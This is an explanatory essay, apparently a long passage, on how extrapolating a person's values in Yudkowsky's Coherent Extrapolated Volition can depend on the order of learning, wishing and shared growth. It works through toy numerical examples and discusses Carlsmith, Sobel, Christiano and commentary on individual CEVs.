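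In that passage, people learn and think before they revise their standards, which is like putting knowledge before the wish. But Yudkowsky also wants to ask whether Fred wants a desire included in his volition before asking what kind of AI Fred's extrapolated volition wants, which sounds more like putting the wish first. The two remarks are compatible if a better-informed Fred answers the question about inclusion, since Yudkowsky doesn't say that the question has to come before Fred learns anything. He also doesn't say which Fred should answer it, and under rule 1 the result is either 0.85 or 4.75 depending on which Fred does.

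Yudkowsky would also allow a second attempt. The procedure could extrapolate until people's medium-distance wishes agreed with one another and did not conflict with long-distance vetoes. If that failed, it could try a different order of evaluation. If that failed too, it should stop, because humankind apparently doesn't want anything in this sense. He stresses that this tests only "two possible orders of evaluation", but doesn't say which two of the 24 possible orders of the four steps he means.

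It makes sense to try only a few orders, because someone who tried all 24 might well find one in which people happened to agree, and that agreement would be poor evidence of what they want. Yudkowsky doesn't consider a search for agreement gerrymandering if it is small, stops at a good enough answer, and doesn't force agreement where there is none. He also wants a human judge to check the result.

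Yudkowsky had not solved the whole problem in 2004. CEV is supposed to predict whether anything we do now threatens things we will value later. But CEV's own actions would shape that future, so its predictions and actions depend on each other. Yudkowsky wrote that he was still thinking about an order of evaluation that would prevent an infinite regress.

### When repetition makes the gap wider

Yudkowsky allows that iterating from different reasonable definitions of volition might lead to different final definitions, each best by its own standard. This doesn't trouble him much as long as we end up somewhere nice to live.

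A small change to the woman's rule has the same effect. People often come to see a strong desire as part of who they are and stop asking whether it is useful. So under rule 2, the woman also endorses any desire with an a of at least 4, and the wish step multiplies a by 1.5 even if b is low. To keep the numbers finite, a cannot rise above 10.

If the knowledge step comes first, a is still 3 at the wish step, which is too low for that step to raise it. Instead, a falls to 0.6 and then towards 0, and the total again approaches 0.25. If the wish step comes first, a is already 4.5 when the woman learns about the shops. Repeating the wish step raises it to 6.75 and then to 10, for a total of 10.25. The repetition widens the gap between the two orders from 3.9 to 10.

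Both results are steady states, and the woman would approve of either once she reached it. In one she is relieved to have stopped fussing, and in the other she can't imagine living without a proper larder, so her approval can't decide between them. In *On the limits of idealized values*, Joe Carlsmith likewise concludes that "self-ratification is too cheap", since someone who brainwashed you into wanting only paperclips could probably also make you see the brainwashing as enlightenment.

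Rule 2 also shows why Yudkowsky needs a starting point. Whether the woman reaches 0.25 or 10.25 depends only on her present desires and the order of the steps.

The threshold of 4 causes the split, while the cap only determines how high the upper result can go. A threshold also makes small errors matter. A year's thought could plausibly leave a anywhere between 2 and 4. If the woman thinks first and a rises to exactly 4, it will climb to 10 even if she learns the facts before the wish step, but if it rises only to 3.9, it will sink towards 0. No judge could measure a desire precisely enough to tell these cases apart.

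### Books, experiences and chance meetings

Path dependence can also arise within a single step. Carlsmith argues that someone who learns every fact, reads every novel and has every relevant experience might still end up with different values depending on the order. Much of ordinary life is path-dependent in this way. In his example, you meet Suzy, who loves the Stoics and cryptocurrency and is about to start a medical residency. You move to Delaware with her, read Seneca and start spending time with libertarians. If you had met someone else that year, you might have read Seneca much later, after you had changed, and been unimpressed.

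He also imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods or direct errors of logic but regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist who hears about it realises that it would work on them too. They now regard the book as something close to brainwashing, but after reading it they would regard it as a more compelling picture of life. If the extrapolation starts with their current wishes, they will leave the book out, but if it starts by having them read everything, they will be glad they read it.

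The woman might face a milder version of this if she read a beautiful memoir by someone who gave away everything they owned. She might find it irresponsible if she read it before learning about the shops, but it might persuade her to empty the cupboard if she read it afterwards, when her stockpile no longer seemed necessary.

These examples show that order could matter, but not how often it does. Carlsmith allows that, apart from obvious missteps, people might reach much the same result whatever order they learnt things in. Even if the results differ, they may have a lot in common. For example, he doubts that any plausible version of himself would devote his life to eating bricks.

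In every order so far, the derived part of the woman's desire for the food store ends at 0.25 once she knows about the shops, because the facts about hunger are the same whenever she learns them. The orders differ only in their effect on the free-standing part. If this is typical, an acquired desire becomes more sensitive to the order of the steps as it becomes more independent of its original purpose.

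### Comparing lives by living them

The philosopher David Sobel raised a related problem in 1994 for theories on which a fully informed adviser decides what is good for a person. He argued that a person can judge some lives only by living them, and that living one life can make it impossible to experience another without bias. Luke Muehlhauser and a co-author who posts as crazy88 have applied Sobel's objections to CEV.

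Suppose an adviser has to compare the woman's life with that of her daughter, who has never kept a store or gone hungry. If the adviser lives the woman's life first, she will remember hunger while living the daughter's and notice every gap on the kitchen shelves. If she lives the daughter's life first, the hungry years will come as a shock that the woman, who had nothing to compare them with, may never have felt. In either order, the adviser experiences at least one of the lives differently from the person who led it.

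Sobel considers a version in which the adviser forgets each life before starting the next and remembers them all at the end. This keeps one life from affecting how the adviser experiences the next, but he objects that suddenly remembering a life may be very unlike living it. The adviser then has to judge the carefree kitchen from the point of view of someone who also remembers starving. Sobel adds that the process might drive the adviser mad.

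One reply is that the adviser does not need to live the lives. Gwern, who reconstructs Sobel's argument in *Against utilitarianism*, reports that Anton Tupa defended this view in a 2006 doctoral thesis. Tupa doubted that knowing what something is like amounts to evaluating it in any important sense. If he is right, the woman could learn enough about life without a food store by asking her daughter. This seems plausible for a half-empty cupboard but less so for hunger, which people who have never gone hungry may badly underestimate.

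Gwern's own reply is that Sobel's argument assumes an adviser who never makes mistakes. That standard would rule out every moral system, since any of them would face some cases it couldn't judge correctly. Muehlhauser and crazy88 similarly argue that CEV only has to find out what people value with reasonable accuracy, not define it.

This is a good answer where order makes a small difference, as it would if the woman's desire came out at 3.1 in one order and 3.4 in another. But it doesn't help with 0.25 and 10.25. A fallible adviser can get close enough to a right answer if there is one, but here neither result seems to be a mistaken version of the other.

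It may be more useful to require less than complete information. In *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, Fumagalli (2025) rejects theories of welfare based on ideal preferences, which people would have with complete information and unlimited cognitive abilities. Fumagalli defends theories based on informed preferences, which people can form from accurate information and careful judgement about the choice in front of them.

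Asking for less also reduces the problem of order, because fewer facts can be presented in far fewer orders. Three facts have 6 possible orders, while ten have more than 3.6 million. The woman mainly needs to know how reliable the shops are, what her store costs and how much of it she throws away, and a judge could present those facts in all 6 orders. Trying every order doesn't guarantee a single answer. Fumagalli notes critics' objection that even informed preferences may vary with the context in which people choose.

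### Neighbours before or after the wish

Order matters more with fifty years of shared growth, because living among other people can change the desire that the woman's wish is about. Suppose her neighbours all love full shelves, with an average value of 6 for a, and living among them moves her own value halfway towards that average. Under rule 1, without repetition, the six orders of knowledge, wish and shared growth give these results.

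| Order | Final a | Final strength |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge, shared growth, wish | 0.9 | 1.15 |
| Shared growth, knowledge, wish | 0.9 | 1.15 |
| Knowledge, wish, shared growth | 3.3 | 3.55 |
| Wish, knowledge, shared growth | 5.25 | 5.5 |
| Wish, shared growth, knowledge | 5.25 | 5.5 |
| Shared growth, wish, knowledge | 6.75 | 7 |

If she learns the facts, becomes who she wishes to be and then lives among the neighbours, her a falls to 0.6 and then rises to 3.3. If she lives among them before the wish step, her a rises to 4.5 and then falls to 0.9. The difference comes from the halfway assumption, under which the neighbours raise her a further the lower it has fallen, so they have the most influence when their step comes last. Swapping knowledge and shared growth when they are adjacent makes no difference, because the neighbours' effect on her does not depend on b. In a real town that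 order might matter, since neighbours who also knew about the shops could lose some of their enthusiasm.

Rule 2 reverses the comparison. The neighbours now raise her a to 4.5, above the threshold, before the wish step, so she endorses the desire and a rises to 6.75. The desire's final strength is 7, compared with 3.55 if the neighbours come last. So we can't tell whether the neighbours' early influence would weaken or protect her desire without knowing whether she tends to embrace strong desires or question useless ones.

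Repeating the steps doesn't settle the matter either. Under rule 1, once she knows the facts, each wish step lowers her desire and each period of company raises it again. After several rounds, her desire alternates between about 0.92 and 3.58 instead of reaching a single steady value, so her result depends on whether the judge stops after the wish or after the company.

### A town that almost keeps its promises

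Whether people keep their promises can depend on the order of the steps even if nobody's wish depends on a belief. In the town described earlier, people do better by keeping their promises if more than half of the others do the same. Suppose that only 45% keep theirs now, and that nobody cares about promises for their own sake but everyone wishes they did. Becoming the people they wish to be would give each of them an a of 0.2.

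If the wish step gives everyone an a of 0.2 before they grow up together, they have reason to keep their promises as long as more than (1 − 0.2)/2, or 40%, of the town does. The town starts at 45%, so the others join in and everyone may end up keeping their word. If they grow up together first, 45% is too few. Those who keep their promises gradually give up, and soon nobody keeps them. The wish step then comes too late, because keeping a promise in a town where nobody else does is worth 0.2, and breaking it is worth 1.

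Repeating the steps would leave both towns as they are. In the second town everyone wants to keep their promises, but anyone who started alone would lose out. They would need to agree to start together, and the four steps can't produce that agreement because they are applied to each person separately. The order of the steps matters much less in a town that starts at 80%, so a judge should find out how close a convention is to collapsing before considering the order.

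### The case for each order

The advantage of putting knowledge before the wish is that the wish doesn't rest on a mistaken belief. When the wish came first, the woman ended up at 4.75 because she had embraced her love of full shelves while she still thought the shops might fail. She could complain, much as Fred does about being given box A, that she would have wished for something else had she known better.

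*Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) offers some formal support. It extends decision theory to agents who are unsure of their own values, and proves that refining those values before committing to trade-offs improves outcomes. The proof assumes that reflection takes almost no time or effort. It also concerns learning what one values, whereas the woman's wish step changes her values. The result therefore supports careful thought before a commitment, but does not establish that facts should always come before wishes.

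Another risk is that people will refuse to learn. Carlsmith observes that some people would happily fix their values and beliefs early and never become well informed. A woman who wished to be the sort of person who never questions her mother's habits might decline to hear about the shops. If her extrapolation applied that wish before she learned more, it would end almost where it began.

On the other hand, learning can change the person whose wish was supposed to guide the process. Connie Rosati worried about how much people would have to change to become fully informed, and Beaulieu tried to answer that worry. The altruist with the novel has good reason to share it, because they will already be an egoist by the time anyone asks whether they want to be one. Yudkowsky has some sympathy with the worry, since he wants a volition to take into account only those desires that the person would want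 it to.

A sensible rule would let the present person veto methods of persuasion but not plain facts. The altruist could refuse to read the novel but would still hear a dry summary of its argument. The woman could refuse a film designed to make her disgusted by flour but would still be told that the shops have several weeks of stock. Once she knew the facts, the judge would ask again who she wished to be. This rule favours truth over a person's wish for ignorance, but so does the proposal itself, which begins with what people would want if they knew more.

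Shared growth gives a similar reason to put the wish last. If the woman lives among the neighbours first, she can then decide whether she is happy with how they changed her, as the extrapolated people might do with trash-talk television, whereas nobody checks the neighbours' influence if they come last. But company can also improve a wish. Someone who has never had close friends may not yet wish to be generous, and could dismiss a fondness for lending out tins before learning what it is like to be needed. The judge would do better to ask about the wish both before and after the fifty years.

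### Taking smaller steps

In real life, people learn, think, make friends and revise their ideals all at once. In a comment on Carlsmith's essay, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano suggested a process closer to this, in which we take "little baby steps each of which ratifies the next". He hoped this would let us avoid picking just any self-approving ideal. Carlsmith thought this version was a reasonable one to defer to.

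Smaller steps reduce the effect of order in the woman's case. Suppose she learns about the shops in three stages, so that b falls from 0.8 to 0.55, then to 0.3 and finally to 0.05. At each stage she also takes a third of a wish step, a change that would equal one full step if made three times. Under rule 1, her desire ends at about 1.42 if the facts come first at each stage and at about 2.55 if the wish does. The gap is about 1.1, down from 3.9 when she took each step whole. With very many tiny stages, both orders would give about 1.6.

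But this figure assumes that facts and wishes change at the same steady rate. If she learnt most of the facts early on, she would end up closer to 0.85, and if she learnt them late, closer to 4.75. With small steps, the result depends on how fast each changes rather than which changes first. Small steps also give her many more chances to notice that something is going wrong. Christiano conceded that even simple steps involve value judgements, because different ways of taking them could balance a person's conflicting desires differently. He compared this to a group, in which early decisions can change who has the power to make later ones.

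## Judging whether the result is stable

Smaller steps bring the woman's possible results closer together, but a judge still has to decide whether they are close enough to act on. To decide, the judge has to run the extrapolation again with something changed and compare the results.

### Four checks

| Check | What the judge does | How an acquired desire can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition | Runs the same steps again on the result | It keeps shrinking or growing, or swings back and forth |
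| Order | Runs the same steps in a different order | It fades if the facts come before the wish, and grows if they come after |
| Starting person | Alters something minor about the person at the start | It survives if the person starts out cheerful, but not if they start out tired |
| Length | Runs the steps for less time, or for more | It survives five years of thought, but not ten |

A desire can pass some of these checks and fail others. If the woman tends to embrace strong desires, her results of 0.25 and 10.25 both survive repetition, but which one she reaches depends on the order. Small differences rarely matter, so the judge should compare what the results would mean in practice. Strengths of 2.8 and 3.3 would both mean helping her keep a modest store.

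Repetition is the check that a result can most easily pass for a bad reason. According to *An overall schema for the friendly AI problems*, an essay on designing safe AI, this kind of process stops when a person's values no longer give them a reason to change, so only those values determine whether it has finished. A mistake can therefore end it too early. For example, someone struggling to reconcile a belief in preserving human cultures with a belief in individual freedom could remove the difficulty by dropping one of them, and would then be unlikely to adopt it again.

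Suppose, with invented numbers, that the woman has a 2% chance of mistakenly dropping her love of full shelves in each round of reflection, and that she never regains it once it's gone. After 50 rounds, the chance that she has lost it is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%, and the loss will look stable in every later round. A commenter on the essay suggests that something similar happened to honouring one's ancestors. Westerners have mostly stopped doing it, although it fits well enough with their other values, because it is a burden and ancestors don't demand it. The man's promise to someone who has died is at risk for the same reason. If a desire disappears during an extrapolation, the judge should find the round in which the person dropped it and ask whether they had a reason to.

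To check whether the result depends on the woman's state at the start, the judge should make only changes that she wouldn't regard as changing who she is. For example, she might start just after lunch, or on a day when the news mentions a lorry strike. In *On the limits of idealized values*, Joe Carlsmith worries that even the method someone picks for working out their values could depend on the weather, their breakfast or the order of their reading. If having eaten lunch determines whether the result is a full cellar or an empty one, the judge has mostly measured her appetite. A childhood without hunger would be too large a change for this check, because it would produce a different woman who never acquired the desire.

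The length check has no natural stopping point. Carlsmith imagines defining what is valuable for him as whatever ten copies of him would want after thinking for a thousand years. He then wonders why it shouldn't be a hundred copies, or a billion years, and compares the exercise to a game of naming the largest number. A judge can at least compare the answers after one, two and five years to see whether they have stopped changing. But if the forty-year-old runner no longer wants to run after fifty years, the reason may be that his body has aged. That would be little evidence of what he wants at forty, so the judge should extend his thinking time without ageing his body.

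A result may also become stable only after the original person can no longer understand it. Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, whose ideal world is full of light bouncing between tiny mirror-like machines. This being can't explain the appeal, beyond saying that it is a bit like happiness and mentioning abstract jazz. It adds that choosing a world of happy puppies instead would be a ridiculous mistake. Carlsmith can't tell whether it has understood something or has turned into an alien, and more years of thought would only take it further from him.

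### Approval after the change

A desire could pass all four checks and still have nothing to do with the person. A procedure that gave everybody the same desires, regardless of what they wanted before, would produce perfectly stable results. Asking the extrapolated woman whether she approves of what she has become is a weak safeguard, because she would probably say yes whatever had happened to her.

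Carlsmith's point about brainwashing is that a process that changes someone's values also gives them a reason to endorse it, because it led them to pursue what they now think is worth pursuing. Their approval therefore has little to do with what they cared about before.

The woman's approval is weak evidence that the extrapolation was good. Suppose she would approve of the result 95% of the time after a good extrapolation and 90% of the time after a bad one. If the judge initially thought the two equally likely, her approval would raise the chance that the extrapolation was good from 50% to 0.95/(0.95 + 0.90), or about 51%. Her disapproval would be more informative, lowering the chance to 0.05/(0.05 + 0.10), or about 33%. These figures are made up, but approval will similarly be weaker evidence than disapproval whenever nearly everybody approves of themselves.

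It helps to ask whether the woman who has stopped caring about her shelves would also accept caring about them again. Arbital's *Reflective stability* describes an agent that settles for anything good enough. It will approve of building another agent like itself, but it may also approve of building one that always pursues the most it can get. The agent is consistent, since it has no objection to how it thinks, but it would also accept thinking differently, so it isn't stable. If the woman would be just as content to start caring again, her approval is no reason to prefer her present state.

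Another possibility is to ask the person who has not yet changed. Arbital's *Reflectively consistent degree of freedom* gives the example of Gandhi, who would refuse a pill that made him want to kill people, although he might be glad of it once he had taken it. Commenters on *Many individual CEVs are probably quite bad*, a 2026 post about extrapolating particular people, suggest trial runs in which a changed version of someone lives for a while, and then the earlier version reads a record of its thoughts and decides whether to make the change again. Short trials would catch sudden mistakes, while longer ones would catch drift, in which each change looks like a reasonable trade-off but thousands of them together produce someone the original would abhor.

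Present selves also make mistakes. Yudkowsky imagines Americans of 1800 looking at the America of 2000, and suspects that even most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage. He expects something about any good future to horrify us. The judge therefore shouldn't treat either self's judgment as final. If the woman dislikes the thought of half-empty shelves now but her later self is happy with them, the judge can ask the later self why and see whether the present woman accepts any of the reasons.

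### Heat in the mouth

Extrapolating a desire can sometimes lead to several outcomes, even when nobody has made a mistake. Suppose someone has always loved heat in the mouth, without realising that chillies and hot soup produce it in different ways. When they learn that spiciness and temperature are separate, they could go on to value spiciness, temperature, both or neither. All four outcomes are consistent, and no further fact about chillies or soup determines which is right.

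Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function* uses a similar example, in which people have valued the warmth of chilli peppers and of a fireplace as if they were one thing. Its default rule is that when something you value turns out to consist of something else, you should feel the same way about that. For example, people who love warmth should go on loving it after learning that it is the motion of particles. For chillies and fireplaces, the rule suggests valuing both, although the entry allows that learning how different they are might change how people feel. It also concedes that someone who stopped caring about warmth would be just as consistent as someone who kept caring, so consistency is not a reason to prefer either response.

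Many acquired desires are like this, because the means and the end used to occur together. In the woman's lean years, having full shelves and being safe from hunger were almost the same thing, so she had no reason to ask which she wanted. Now that she can have one without the other, she could care about the shelves, the safety or both. She is unlikely to stop caring about hunger, but whether she will keep caring about the shelves is as open as the question about chillies.

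Arbital also suggests imagining that you had always known the truth, and asking what you would have grown up valuing. This works quite well for heat in the mouth, since a child who knew the difference could easily learn to like chillies and soup separately, but it is harder to apply to the woman. If she had known as a girl that the shops would be reliable decades later, she would still have needed a store in the meantime, and might have come to love it anyway. She probably wouldn't have if the shops had been reliable from the start, but then the judge would be changing her life as well as her knowledge.

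The argument for the default rule is that people who dropped every value that turned out to be more complicated than they thought might end up valuing nothing. This is a good reason to keep most of one's values, but only weak support for keeping any particular one. The woman could lose her love of full shelves and still value many other things. The rule is most useful as a tiebreaker, when she has looked for a reason to drop the desire and found none.

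### What to do with an unstable result

Yudkowsky says that where the extrapolation has a lot of spread, CEV should leave options open and wait for people to decide. For the lover of heat, that means keeping both chillies and soup available.

He also sets a higher standard for "do this" than for "don't do that". CEV needs more agreement the narrower the future it steers people towards, and less agreement the narrower the future it steers them away from. The narrower the future to be avoided, the more distant the selves who warn against it can be. This is why the incomprehensible selves who prize cheesecake can protect existing cheesecakes but can't order people to make more.

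Yudkowsky gives no figures for these standards, so suppose a judge requires the same result in 90% of runs before changing something, but in only 20% before preventing a change. The judge extrapolates the woman in 20 ways, varying the order, the starting mood and the length. In 13 runs she wants her shelves nearly empty, and in 7 she would badly miss what was on them. The 65% in favour of emptying them is too low to act on, but the 35% against is enough to stop anyone else from doing it. These percentages aren't probabilities, because they depend on which runs the judge chose to include. Adding ten more runs that began with the neighbours could change them considerably.

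A drawback of this caution is that the woman keeps her worry about gaps even if she would be happier without it. Yudkowsky came to treat these rules as optional extras because of a related doubt. If CEV needed near-unanimous agreement to change anything, people might never escape the programmers' early mistakes. The rule that everyone must compromise would be especially hard to remove, since people would have to compromise on removing it.

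When a result is too chaotic even for this, a new AI should visibly stop, but instability in one place needn't stop everything. CEV can leave alone the matters on which people's extrapolated wishes don't agree, such as pizza toppings. If they agreed on nothing, not even on wanting to stay alive, Yudkowsky would suspect that the method was at fault. One could then try another method, but in 2004 he allowed only about three attempts. He later warned in a wiki entry that if a project needed a dozen, the one that finally passed would probably be the first whose flaws were all hidden.

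One can also help people whose wishes never become consistent. Yudkowsky describes someone who prefers onions to pineapple on a pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. A helper could offer all three at once, find out which one the person enjoys most, or just make sure the pizza isn't poisonous and let them choose. The helper could also work out what the person would ask for after learning that their preferences are circular. If that answer varies wildly with how the helper explains this, Yudkowsky would go back to one of the simpler methods.

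### Food, promises and running under these rules

The woman's wish not to go hungry passes every check, so a judge can act on it by keeping the town supplied and telling her about the shops. The free-standing part of her desire fails the order check, and perhaps others. The judge should therefore not clear her shelves or dig her a bigger cellar, but should stop her daughter from throwing out the tins while she is away.

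Her desire for full shelves needs more protection than the tins. She can buy more tins on Saturday if someone throws hers away and she wants them back, but if someone talks her out of caring about full shelves, she may never care again, and she won't complain about it. A judge who isn't sure should start with the changes that are easiest to undo, such as leaving one shelf empty for a month.

The man's desire to keep his promises to living people is stable in a town where most people keep theirs. In a town close to the tipping point, it fails the check on the starting person, because a few more broken promises at the start could end the practice. His neighbours could agree to prevent that. Under the unequal standards, they wouldn't need to be certain that the practice would otherwise collapse.

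The result for his promise to someone who has died is less stable, since a year's thought could lead him to keep it or break it. Suppose he promised his father never to sell the orchard. He can still sell it next year, but he can't easily buy it back, so the lower standard for "don't" favours waiting. The standards help less if he promised never to speak to his brother, who is now ill. He can't undo breaking the promise or missing the last chance to talk. No option stays open for long, and the judge can only tell him what the different runs found and leave the decision to him.

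In nearly every extrapolation, the runner wants to go running several times a week. The extrapolations differ on why, and on whether he should go before breakfast, but the decision to keep the park open doesn't depend on either question. Whether he loves running or only wants its benefits would matter if a surgeon offered an operation that would cure his knee pain but end his running. The judge should then want much stronger evidence that he runs only for his health before recommending the operation.

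### Whether different procedures would agree

This caution would matter less if most reasonable procedures reached the same result. Carlsmith takes this hope seriously. Perhaps, after some point, more thought, more copies and more checking make no difference. But someone still has to choose which procedure to extend without limit, so we must also hope that many different procedures agree. When a reader asked him about this in the comments, he called it an empirical question and guessed that individuals' conclusions would be fairly sensitive to where they started.

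The case for a stable result is strongest for beliefs. Suppose the woman starts with odds of 4 to 1 that she will need her store, which is her original 80%. One piece of news about the shops divides the odds by 4, and another divides them by 19. Whichever she hears first, she ends at 1 to 19, or 5%. A participant in the discussion of *Many individual CEVs are probably quite bad* argues that values would behave the same way if people were fully coherent. Order seems to matter, on this view, only because we read new information in light of the old and never go back to reread the old in light of the new. The participant argues that even tastes rest on hidden beliefs. Someone who enjoys feeling superior could ask whether they really are, and the enjoyment might change.

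Another participant replies with the example of acquired tastes. Most people dislike coffee, beer and blue cheese at first, but some persist and come to love them. Someone who loves beer is glad they persisted, while someone who never persisted doesn't miss it, so both outcomes are stable and which one a person reaches depends on their history. The first participant answers that an early pleasure may not last, and mentions taking prescribed opioids, which felt wonderful the first time but eventually stopped being enjoyable.

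That is a good reason to run an extrapolation for longer, but one person's experience of opioids is weak evidence about beer. A taste also has no equivalent of the 1 to 19, because the free-standing part of a desire isn't an estimate that later evidence could correct. Some tastes do rest on hidden beliefs, which makes them more derived than they look. But in the experiments on learned likings, removing whatever had made people like a thing didn't reliably remove the liking, so it's unlikely that all tastes rest on such beliefs.

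Readers of Habryka's April 2026 post, *Vladimir Putin's CEV is probably not that bad*, disagreed over the same question on a much larger scale. Habryka accepts that people may diverge greatly as they reflect, but expects the vast majority, including most of those we call evil, to want a world full of flourishing beings. Habryka argues that much of what looks like evil in rulers comes from the need to keep power by buying off cronies and crushing rivals. Without that need, Putin would probably not want an authoritarian regime. In the terms used here, Habryka thinks most of a tyrant's cruelty is derived.

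One commenter, Thane Ruthenis, thinks that plenty of people enjoy having power over others for its own sake. Ruthenis also describes a zealot who wants sinners to burn in hell. This wish might remain after the zealot learnt that there was no God, because it may have become part of the zealot's picture of a just world. Habryka replies that people generally want true beliefs, and that few would still want a hell if they knew everything. This answers the worry only if the wish still depends on belief in God. A zealot who has come to want the punishment for its own sake could lose that belief and still want sinners to burn.

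Another comment on the post raises a problem for all four checks. Someone who hates Bob enough may foresee that honest reflection would lead them to give up that hatred, and may arrange their reflection to prevent this. Their hatred would then survive repetition, reordering and any number of years. A judge who finds a very stable desire should ask whether the person ever allowed themselves a chance to lose it. Other commenters doubted that Putin would reflect much at all. None of them had evidence about what anyone would want after extrapolation. Habryka suggested a survey on one disputed point, whether people would rather go on believing false things.

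Some disagreement between procedures is harmless. Carlsmith notes that some people are bald even though nobody can say exactly how little hair makes a person bald. People who can't agree on a voting system can still unanimously reject one that is terrible for everybody. If one procedure left the woman with thirty tins and another with fifty, there would be no good reason to delay her extrapolation until philosophers had chosen between them.

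Differences between definitions of volition are more worrying. One definition might keep every desire that a person would endorse after reflection, and another only those they could give a reason for. The woman's love of full shelves might survive under the first and disappear under the second, and each definition would look right to someone who had reflected by its rules. Arbital explains why greater intelligence wouldn't remove such a difference. As a mind gets smarter, it will probably correct a misunderstanding of general relativity, but if it wants paperclips, it will keep wanting them and get better at making them.

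Yudkowsky suggests that CEV could survey the possible starting definitions and where each one leads, and see whether humane philosophers would consider one the best. If several are good enough, his response is "okay. Whatever", provided that we end up in a nice place to live. He adds that a bird chirping outside the programmers' window could also change the distant future. That is true, but the definition, unlike the bird's song, is a choice somebody has to make. Somebody also has to judge whether the place is nice, because the residents of each place will probably say theirs is. "Whatever" is a poor answer when the places differ in whether anyone burns in hell, though it is reasonable when they differ in how many tins people keep.

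Even complete agreement among extrapolations might not bind the person. A friend of Carlsmith's was distressed that his idealised self might turn out like Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. Carlsmith answered that the friend could reject that self, even if every procedure led to it, because what he would become is only one more fact for him to respond to. The woman could likewise learn that every extrapolation ends with her indifferent to her shelves, and still go out on Saturday for more tins. Yudkowsky would let her refusal settle the matter, at least between friends.
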